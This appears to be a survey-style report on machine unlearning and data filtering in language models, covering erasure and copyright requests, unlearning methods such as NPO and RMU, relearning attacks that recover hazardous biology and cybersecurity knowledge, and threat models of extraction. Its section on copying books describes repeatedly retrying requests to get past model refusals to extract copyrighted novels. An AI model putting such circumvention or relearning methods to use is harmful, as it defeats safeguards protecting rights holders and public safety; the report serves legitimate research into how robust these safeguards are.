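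Erasure requests are the clearest example of information that developers want removed only after training. Someone may not know that a company has collected her data until the model answers a question about her. If she asks the company to delete it, California's privacy law gives the company 45 days to respond, which it can extend to 90. Thousands of people might make such requests, and retraining a large model for each one would be impractical. Liu suggests collecting the requests and handling them together the next time the developer retrains the model, perhaps once a year. Regulators could require this and set the deadlines. Until the model is retrained, the developer would have to either suppress the information or leave it available.

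Retraining also requires the developer to decide what to leave out. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks an image company to delete her pictures. They ask whether the company should also delete family photographs that include her relatives, or a stranger's photograph in which she is in the background. Some of her data will stay in the model unless the company deletes these photographs too, but other people may want to keep them there.

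Copyright owners also often object after a model has been trained. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work and might order a company to destroy a model that counts as an infringing copy. Cooper and colleagues note that people downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from the model-sharing site Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025 alone. If Meta retrained the model without *Harry Potter*, those people would still have the old version.

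Payment may be a better remedy than deletion in some of these cases. Liu gives the example of Bob eating Alice's cheesecake without asking. Alice would much rather he paid for it or gave her another than vomited it up. A novelist may likewise prefer a licence fee, but payment is less likely to satisfy someone whose home address the model gives out.

Developers can also discover hazards late. In 2025, Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer can forecast such an ability but can test for it only once the model exists.

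Liu thinks that when no law requires a correction, a developer can accept evidence that the method works well enough, but a person with a legal right to deletion may expect proof.

### Filtering before training

Developers who know in advance what they want to keep out can delete the relevant documents before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biological hazards by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents related to the biology questions in WMDP.

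The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology, and a text search let through every training document with fewer than two of these terms. These documents made up about 92% of the pretraining data. In the second stage, a small classifier checked whether each remaining document was actually about the unwanted subject. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

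The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word search had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final training stage on more specialised text. A weaker version filtered the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96%. So nearly half of the flagged documents in that stage were classified as harmless enough to keep, which gives some idea of how much ordinary science the stronger filter discards.

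O'Brien and colleagues revised the WMDP biology questions before using them to measure what the models had learned, because always choosing the longest answer on the original test gives a score of 46%, far above chance. They made one multiple-choice set of 868 questions by discarding those that three other models could answer without seeing the question. For another set, of 1,076 questions, they had the model score each answer separately instead of choosing from a list. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second set. They did somewhat better on the multiple-choice set, where circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge more effectively than filtering did. Circuit breaking retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text.

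The advantage of filtering appeared when the experimenters tried to teach the models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than the models with circuit breaking, and most earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if it had never been in their weights.

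O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They think getting good text to train on would be harder, given how much the WMDP questions and documents cost to produce. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two processors once they had the data.

The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology. Their evidence on legitimate biology is less complete, because their check on harmless knowledge left out virology and medical genomics, which overlapped too much with what the filter was supposed to remove. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it means the check doesn't measure the effect on the scientists who would miss the material most. The researchers also warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect. Their models were small, weaker than other open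 models of similar size, and not trained to hold conversations, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

Adding false information to the training data did not improve on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then trained the filtered models further on the rewritten versions. This often raised the models' scores on a test of hazardous biology, perhaps because they became familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

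The major laboratories have reported much less about their own filtering. By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and other developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

Filtering also has limits that a better classifier would not overcome, one of which is that a user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, giving them the relevant abstract with each question, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a supplied abstract. A model with a search tool could find such passages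 itself, though the user could probably find them too. This limit is useful when people can use a model only through its developer's service, because the developer can give approved scientists a database of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. In a 2025 paper separate from TOFU, Maini and colleagues filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than models trained without filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any special knowledge. If they are right, their results support filtering out laboratory protocols but give little reason to expect that filtering out insults would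 work as well.

Sometimes the unwanted content also appears in documents that nobody thought to exclude. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers used only pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's personal photographs, some apparently from Disney World. The model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked.

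## Why information stays in a model after training to withhold it

A developer who has not kept something out of the training data can either retrain from scratch or change the finished model. Most developers train the model to refuse requests for the information. Unlearning methods are meant to remove the information itself, but when researchers test the resulting models closely, they usually find much of it still there.

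### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training is ordinary fine-tuning on questions the model should not answer, each paired with a refusal. The training raises the probability of the refusal's tokens. For a forget set, the refusal can be a fixed sentence such as "I don't know". *SoK*, a 2025 survey of unlearning by Ren and colleagues, classes this as suppression.

Suppose the model used to begin every answer about where the woman in Truro lives with "She lives in". After refusal training, it begins 99% of its answers with "I can't help" and 1% with the old words. The loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the training examples, is then very low. But no example shows what should follow "She lives in", so the model isn't trained to predict anything different after those words. If Truro still has a probability of 5% at that point, the model names it in one answer out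 of 2,000. Any prompt that makes the model start with "She lives in" brings the rate back to one in 20.

Refusal training changes the weights, so it might disturb what they encode about a person. But the training objective doesn't require this, because a model that has lost a fact and a model that only refuses to state it can reach the same loss.

### Three unlearning methods

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. The loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Training normally lowers this loss, and gradient ascent raises it for the forget set. Used alone, it quickly damages everything else the model does, so gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

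Loss = −Loss(forget set) + α × Loss(retain set)

A larger α better protects the model's other abilities. The first term lowers the probability of every token in the forget set, including harmless ones. *SoK* gives the example "The author of *Watermelon on the Moon* was born in 1988", where only the year needs to be removed but the method also makes "The author of" and "was born in" less likely. The term also has no lower limit. Cutting a probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the loss as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%, so the method keeps lowering the text's probability long after the text has become improbable.

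Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. Let r be the probability the model now gives a forget-set text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The published loss is

−(2/β) × log σ(−β log r), averaged over the forget set,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β is a positive setting. This simplifies to (2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ). Differentiating it shows that NPO pushes down a text's log probability 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ) times as hard as gradient ascent does. At the start r is 1, and the two methods push equally hard. With β = 1, the factor falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. That is why NPO does less damage to the rest of the model. It also means that NPO loses most of its force once the text is much less likely than it was, which is not the same as being as unlikely as it would be for a model that had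 never seen it.

Representation misdirection (RMU) doesn't push down any particular answer. It acts on hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer between the prompt and the prediction:

Loss = average of ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x_f) is the hidden state at a chosen layer for a forget-set text, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far along u the target lies. The first term pulls the hidden states for forget-set texts towards this meaningless target. The second keeps the hidden states for retain-set texts, h(x_r), close to the original model's, h₀(x_r). Later layers can't use the altered hidden states, so the model gives a wrong answer or gibberish. But a model can satisfy both terms by detecting that a prompt concerns the forbidden subject and overwriting the hidden state, while the facts remain in its weights.

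There is good evidence that a model can keep information after training to withhold it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that Łucki and colleagues altered an unlearned model's internal activations, without changing any weights, and raised its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They concluded that unlearning is not meaningfully more robust than safety fine-tuning, and that both mainly obscure knowledge.

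### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all next tokens sum to one, so any probability that unlearning removes from one token must go to others. Suppose that, before unlearning, the model continues "She lives in" with Truro 60% of the time, Cornwall 25%, London 10% and Leeds 5%. The forget set contains only "She lives in Truro". If unlearning reduces Truro to zero and the other three keep their proportions, Cornwall rises to 62.5%. Searching the model's answers for "Truro" will then find nothing, but most of them will say Cornwall, whose only city is Truro.

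In practice, the most likely alternative tends to gain more than its share. The model computes each probability from a raw score. If gradient ascent could adjust these scores directly, a small step would raise every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so Cornwall's score would rise two and a half times as much as London's. A real model adjusts weights that affect many scores at once, so this is only an approximation, but experiments show the same pattern. *ReLearn* (2025) calls it a "probability seesaw" and shows a case where the original model's second most likely token became the most likely after NPO. If that token begins a revealing answer, the model can disclose the information in its first word. *ReLearn* also found that when a model had put nearly all its probability on one token, suppressing that token spread the probability over random ones.

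The same thing happens with whole answers. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked the probabilities of responses during unlearning and found that gradient ascent and NPO both moved probability from the reference answer to other likely responses, mostly paraphrases of it. Gradient ascent kept pushing probability away and later destroyed these responses too. NPO left the probability on them, and its answers stayed much closer in meaning to the forgotten text than a retrained model's did. So NPO does less damage to the model partly because it removes less of the information.

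Unlearning can also make a correct sentence less likely without removing the fact in it. If it cuts the probability of the opening words "The full name of the author is" to a hundredth, the whole answer becomes a hundred times less likely, even if the model is just as likely as before to give the name after those words. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) measured this on questions with a fixed form and found that unlearning suppressed the template words more than the key words. Training the model on other sentences of the same form then restored the facts more readily than training it on text about the same topic. Rewording the forget set in varied ways before unlearning made the facts harder to recover.

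Unlearned models also process the forget set differently from both retained and unseen data. *SoK* describes an experiment with TOFU's invented authors that compared a model's hidden states for forgotten authors, retained authors and authors it had never seen. If the model had lost its information about the forgotten authors, its hidden states for them should have resembled those for the never-seen authors. After unlearning, the hidden states for retained and never-seen authors were still close together, but those for forgotten authors formed a distant cluster. The model also failed on ordinary questions when a question about a forgotten author was added. *SoK* concludes that gradient ascent suppresses information, whatever its designers intended, by turning the forget set into a signal for giving bad answers.

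### Facts that share passages and weights

Training a model more aggressively to withhold unwanted facts can also damage wanted ones, because they share weights. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that the internal representations of different people, brands or groups can overlap even when they have no obvious connection, so that removing one damages the model's knowledge of another. They warn that someone could exploit this by making a legitimate request to delete one subject to harm another.

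Removing information also damages a model's general knowledge. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used RMU to remove WMDP's cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. The model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 65.1% to 52.8%. Removing the biology knowledge lowered it to 45.5%. *SoK* calculates that if each removal request reduced a model's usefulness by 3%, twenty in a row would reduce it by about 45%.

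In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) studied what happens when wanted and unwanted facts appear in the same passage. They used 862 facts about 100 invented people, along with TOFU's 200 invented authors, and fine-tuned several small models on the same facts arranged in different ways. In one arrangement, each fact had its own training texts; in another, each paragraph combined several facts, as in "Richard Perry, born in 1956 in Maryland, works as an airline pilot". They then tried to make the models forget one or a few facts from each paragraph and keep the rest, as a developer would if Perry asked for his birthplace to be removed but not his job.

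The experimenters tested gradient ascent and a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. Both methods can run at any strength, so the experimenters plotted how much wanted knowledge remained as the unwanted knowledge disappeared, and measured the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means the model loses wanted and unwanted knowledge at the same rate.

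Facts with their own training texts scored around 0.6 or higher. Facts from shared paragraphs scored close to 0.5 in all but one of the combinations of model, data and method in the main experiments, so the methods could hardly separate facts that shared a paragraph. Removing whole paragraphs worked better, and so did removing single facts from paragraphs that gave each fact its own sentence. Removal therefore depends on how a paragraph is worded as well as on which facts appear together. Wu and colleagues suspect that a model trained on mixed paragraphs ties all the facts about a person to that person's name, though they didn't test this directly.

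Facts to be forgotten were harder to remove if the training data stated them in three wordings instead of one, but easier to remove if the retained facts had three wordings instead. When both sets of facts had three, unlearning worked better overall. The models learned all these facts in fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether facts learned in pretraining behave the same way. There is some evidence that repeating a fact has a similar effect in pretraining. Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) describes experiments by Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach on Olmo-7B, a model with public pretraining data. The more often a fact's two terms, such as a country and its capital, appeared together in that data, the harder the fact was to erase.

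Even after a method removes a fact, such as where Carlos was on Thursday, it may still be possible to infer that fact from others the method left in the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that tests that ignore these connections overstate how well unlearning has worked.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined a 2023 model that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model answered questions about the books as well as the original model did, and it had lost knowledge of related subjects. This showed that one method had failed. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduced a general test for such methods.

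The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model trained in that world would have different weights. Under a strict definition of unlearning, a method that fully removes the date should leave nothing in the weights from which anyone could tell the two worlds apart. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) must be zero, where Y is the answer to a question, θ is the trained weights and U is the unlearning method.

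Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it:

1. Choose a set of facts, none of which helps anyone guess another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, called T.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, called V.

Retraining on T can undo a general tendency to withhold answers, but it can't teach the model the facts in V. If the model then answers questions about V correctly, the information must already have been in the weights.

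Each experiment used 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain statements, then retrained and tested on multiple-choice questions. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Their measure, the recovery rate, is

accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

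| Data set | Content | Where the model learned it | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | At least 88% for all three methods |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into subjects with little in common | Pretraining | At least 88% for all three methods |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions, filtered to reduce overlap | Pretraining | At least 88% for all three methods |
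| Random Birthdays | Random names and birth years | Fine-tuning by the experimenters | High for RMU, under 35% for the other two |

The recovery rate doesn't subtract correct guesses, so it overstates how much information came back. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 70.4%, the rate is 88%, but the model has recovered about 83% of its accuracy above chance. If the original model scores close to 100%, guessing alone gives a rate of about 25%, so the rates under 35% for two of the methods suggest that they removed nearly all the birthdays, or at least made them unrecoverable by this test.

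Deeb and Roger raised the strength of RMU on the Years set, which contains pretrained facts, until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Retraining still recovered much of the unlearned material. These methods therefore fail for reasons beyond the need to keep the model useful.

They also checked that the test can find facts they knew to be in the model. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it scored 98%, then ran gradient difference on only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays could not change. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays targeted for removal, compared with 82% on similar birthdays in the retain set. Retraining raised accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 83%.

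The result for birthdays the model learned through ordinary fine-tuning supports the worry that success on TOFU or MUSE may not carry over to information learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse, but they tried only one such data set.

### What newer methods achieve

Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on methods from 2025 and 2026. The table shows accuracy on held-out WMDP cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives about 25%, and the MMLU score after unlearning.

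| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B | After unlearning | After retraining on T | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The model trained with RMU regained about 91% of its original accuracy above chance, while the one trained with the best combination of methods regained about 20%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. MLP Breaking changes the outputs of the parts of each layer that seem to store facts until those outputs no longer resemble the originals. CIR, which Sondej and Yang introduced in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), removes the most common directions of variation from each weight update. MCU, which Xiao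 and colleagues added, removes them from the hidden states or outputs before computing the loss.

Their explanation is that a few directions account for most of the variation in a model's internal activity, and many unrelated texts share them. Ordinary unlearning mostly moves the model along these directions, and so does retraining, which makes the change easy to reverse. In their simplified analysis, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

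1 − exp(−c × σ² × T),

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

By the same formula, an attacker who trains a hundred times longer would catch up. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice the updates along the minor directions would cancel out, but their argument depends on assumptions about the attacker's training data. CIR also improved RMU less on biology than on cybersecurity. On biology, it lowered accuracy after retraining only from 49.8% to 47.6%, compared with 64.0% for the original model.

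Other recent claims rest on easier tests. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) gives an example using a single four-option question about a birthday. After retraining on T, the models unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference and wrong-answer training all gave the birthday again, while the model unlearned with the paper's own method, KUnBR, did not. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that facts forgotten with its method, JensUn++, did not return after further training on the retain set. That result is useful to a developer who expects to keep fine-tuning a model, but the retain set contains none of the forgotten facts, so training on it is less likely to undo the suppression than training on T.

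A low score after retraining doesn't prove that the information was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and then retraining on T would not reveal the facts in V. Their test also needs separate facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* reports that a simpler measure, the probability of generating a harmful answer, can keep falling during unlearning without the forgetting becoming any more robust.

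### When the test teaches the answer

Some recovery tests supply the information they are meant to recover. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trains unlearned models on the forget set again and measures how fast their answers improve. A model that had never seen the facts would improve too, so judging whether unlearning failed requires a baseline for the speed of relearning. The experiment includes one, a model retrained without the forget set. The new method, DareU, resisted relearning better than gradient ascent or NPO but not as well as the retrained model.

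Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that the problem can arise even when the training and test questions concern different people. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose considerably, although its training had included nothing about them. Presumably the questions share patterns that help with guessing. If an unlearned model improved in the same way, a tester might wrongly conclude that it had retained the facts.

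The second objection concerns the format of the answers. After retraining, unlearned models mostly recovered their accuracy on the WMDP biology questions when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. They recovered much less when it compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially if they had been unlearned with NPO. Similarly, with an automatically optimised prompt, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. A high score by letter may therefore be weak evidence that a user could get the information in a chat.

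Feng and colleagues also calculate that a 100-token prompt of this kind can carry about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode the correct answers it produced. The prompt therefore had room for the answers, but the calculation doesn't show that it contained them. The search for the prompt used fewer than ten questions, which can't have supplied the answers to hundreds of others, but it also used the original model, which contained those answers. The objection is therefore possible but unproven for prompts, and much better supported for retraining on TOFU.

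Deeb and Roger's design largely avoids this problem, because the facts in V are meant to be impossible to guess from T. They checked this for the birthdays by training a model on T that had never learned any of them. It reached at most 31.2% on V, and part of the excess over the 25% expected from guessing may be luck, since they reported the best result from several training settings. They had no such control for the pretrained facts. The Years result still seems safe, because learning the date of one event is little help in guessing the date of another. The WMDP-Deduped result is less certain. Choosing the longest answer works better than guessing on the original biology questions, and a model could learn to do this from T unless the filtering removed the pattern.

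Retraining on very little data also avoids the objection. Łucki and colleagues took a model whose accuracy on the WMDP biology questions had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Training it on five samples from the retain set raised its accuracy to 62.4%. Although Feng and colleagues have doubts about recovery tests, they accept this as a sign of weak unlearning, since five samples of permitted text can't teach a model hundreds of facts about hazardous biology.

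The most convincing control for pretrained knowledge is a similar model that never had it, such as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues. Further training on Wikipedia text brought out hazardous knowledge only in the models with circuit breaking, so the knowledge can't have come from that text.

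## The kinds of users who ask the same thing many times

Retraining a model to recover forgotten facts requires its weights, but most people who want information from a deployed model can only ask it questions. Their chances of getting the information depend partly on how often they ask and whether they can recognise the right answer. A threat model describes who might try to get something out of a system, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they can make. A developer who claims to have deleted something needs a threat model because the claim may hold when a curious customer questions the model but fail when a publisher's lawyers do.

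*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* classifies attackers by access. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read answers. A grey-box attacker also knows something about the model, such as its architecture or that its developer used a particular unlearning method. A white-box attacker has the model itself. According to the survey, suppression is sufficient against casual black-box attempts, but not against someone with the same access who searches systematically for a prompt that works. Classifying by access alone puts these two attackers in the same group, although they differ in persistence.

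### Five differences between askers

A user who asks enough times is likely to get even an improbable answer eventually. Repeating the same question leaves the probabilities unchanged, but rewording it may make the information more probable. Some users can check whether a leaked answer is true without relying on the model, for example by calling a phone number it gave them. A user who wants a single fact needs only one good answer, while one who wants a novel needs hundreds in the right order. Users' access also varies, from a chat window to a copy of the model's weights.

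*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) suggests that a developer could set its risk tolerance by estimating how many queries an attacker can make. That number varies widely among the six groups below. The entries are rough, and one person can belong to several groups.

| Who asks | Attempts | Adapts questions | Outside check | Wants | Usual access |
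|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, taken together | Billions, but few each | Not in order to get a leak | Usually none | Nothing in particular | Chat window |
| One person regenerating answers | A few to a few dozen | Little | Depends on what they already know | One fact | Chat window |
| Litigants, auditors, researchers | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands | Often | Complete, if they have the original | Proof, or a leak rate | API, sometimes logs or weights |
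| Bulk copiers | Hundreds for a book, possibly far more for an ability | Yes | Partial | A whole text or ability | API |
| People seeking harmful help | Varies widely | Yes | Weak or expensive | One procedure, with every step right | Chat window, API or downloaded weights |
| Automated agents | As many as the budget allows | Yes | Whatever their tools provide | Whatever the task requires | API |

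### Ordinary users, taken together

A model can leak memorised text even when no one is trying to extract it. If one conversation in a million contains a memorised passage, about 10,000 out of ten billion conversations will contain one.

The copyright lawsuits against OpenAI have produced some estimates of the real rate. The company had kept tens of billions of ChatGPT logs. According to Lee (2026) in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the news publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that a keyword search linked to the plaintiffs' works. A magistrate judge ordered the company to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

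OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in the sample, or 0.00012%, according to the legal brief described in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI had earlier argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the publishers conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations potentially supported their claim. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI says no more than 0.00007% of the logs reproduced books by the authors who are also suing, typically a few dozen words at a time, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

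All these figures come from OpenAI's own filings, and the publishers dispute the evidence behind them. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence and misrepresented its ability to search its logs. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid as newspapers say ChatGPT was trained on stolen news*). The court could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of 11 November 2026, the judge had not yet taken up the parties' requests to decide the main questions without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

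Even if the lowest count is right, it doesn't measure how likely a person is to get an article by asking for it, because the 20 million conversations presumably include a great many about recipes, homework and spreadsheets. If only one in a thousand concerned a particular news article, the 24 cases would come from 20,000 relevant conversations, a rate of 0.12% instead of 0.00012%. The lower rate is still the right one for estimating the total number of verbatim reproductions, which would be about 12,000 in ten billion logs if the sample is representative.

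Some of those users may have wanted the text. OpenAI complains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the newspaper hopes to find people using ChatGPT to get round its paywall. But most ordinary users have no reason to compare an answer with its source, so they wouldn't notice a leak. In the lawsuit, the experts who search the logs afterwards can make that comparison.

### One person who regenerates answers

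Anyone using a chat window can press a button to have the model answer again, and a few attempts may be enough to reproduce training text. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, an openly available model. Given the first 50 tokens of a training passage, the model reproduced the next 36 correctly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The true next token was only the second most likely, so the model picked a different one and the rest of its output diverged from the original. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 remaining tokens, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

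Refusals can vary too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with the identical one, even with the temperature set to zero. A developer who tests each question once could therefore record a refusal for a question the model would answer on another try.

How much a user learns from repeated answers depends on what they already know. Suppose a man asks a model twenty times where his former partner lives, and it answers London ten times, Leeds five times, York four times and Truro once. A stranger would probably conclude that she lives in London. If the man remembers that she always wanted to move back to Cornwall, one mention of Truro, a city there, is enough. He may be the person she most wants to hide from, and he needed only twenty attempts and no technical knowledge.

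### Litigants, auditors and researchers

A publisher that sues over its own articles can check a model's output exactly against the originals, which it owns. It wants proof that the model can reproduce them. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's and Microsoft's tools can recite its content verbatim, and cites "scores of examples" collected in an exhibit.

Litigants have good reason to keep querying a model until they have examples of it copying their works. Ahmed and colleagues observe that in two American lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta, both decided in 2025, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not brought compelling evidence that the models could output such copies. A German court found that both a model's outputs and the text memorised in its weights can infringe copyright, though that ruling was under appeal when the book study appeared.

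An exhibit of successes doesn't show how rare they were. Sixty copied articles from 100 prompts would suggest that almost any reader could get one, while sixty from a million would suggest that hardly anybody would. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to order the plaintiffs to produce the prompts and outputs used to create the exhibit, and to let it question the consultant who worked on it. A complete set would let the court see the failed attempts, but they wouldn't refute the claim that the model memorised the articles, because a long verbatim copy is evidence of memorisation even if it took many attempts to get.

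Auditors and researchers usually want to know how often a model reproduces a passage, so they have to count failures as well as successes. To check their own probability calculations, Hayes and colleagues had a model produce 1,000 answers for each of 250 training passages, or 250,000 in total, and they had the correct continuations to compare them with. Such a study can measure that rate, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen to someone who didn't have the passage to compare.

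### Copying whole books

Bulk copiers want to extract a body of text or an ability from a model. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested how much of a book such a person could extract from four commercial models. They supplied only a short opening from each book, then repeatedly asked for more. The models from Google and xAI complied from the start. Those from Anthropic and OpenAI refused at first, and the experimenters needed repeated attempts to get past the safeguards. The table gives their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

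| Model | Attempts to get past the initial refusal | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |

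The share counts only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appear in the right order, so it leaves out short coincidental matches and probably some real copying. As a control, the experimenters tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and no model could continue it.

The results for *Harry Potter* are unusually high. The study covered thirteen older books, and most runs recovered 10% or less of the text. The books were mostly chosen because an earlier study had found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984* and two books that are out of copyright. The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't show which one had memorised most. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but a further experiment recovered more by restarting at each chapter and retrying after refusals.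 The study tested the services of 2025, which their developers have since replaced with newer models. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the procedure in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems three months later.

Someone who only wants to read the book would do better to get it elsewhere, since $120 is more than most novels cost. The study repeats an earlier remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". The $120 figure matters more when the text isn't for sale, such as a company's confidential manual that got into the training data, but then the copier has no original to check the extracted text against.

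When the study's experimenters asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a plausible scene in which Ser Waymar Royce faces the Others in a snowy forest. The characters and events come from the book, but the share of the text recovered was 0%. In most of the runs, a model reproduced at least part of the first chapter and then drifted away from the real text. The experimenters could see where the drift began because they had the book. Someone trying to copy the book from a model without having the original might take the invented pages for George R. R. Martin's.

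A copier who wants an ability can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, so no single answer has to be right. If the ability is writing proofs, an automatic proof checker can discard every invalid one. A weaker check lets some wrong answers into the training data, and Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) warn in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this can make the resulting model worse. Still, a few bad examples among thousands may matter less to the copier than one bad step does to someone following a recipe.

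### Finding the right answer among a hundred

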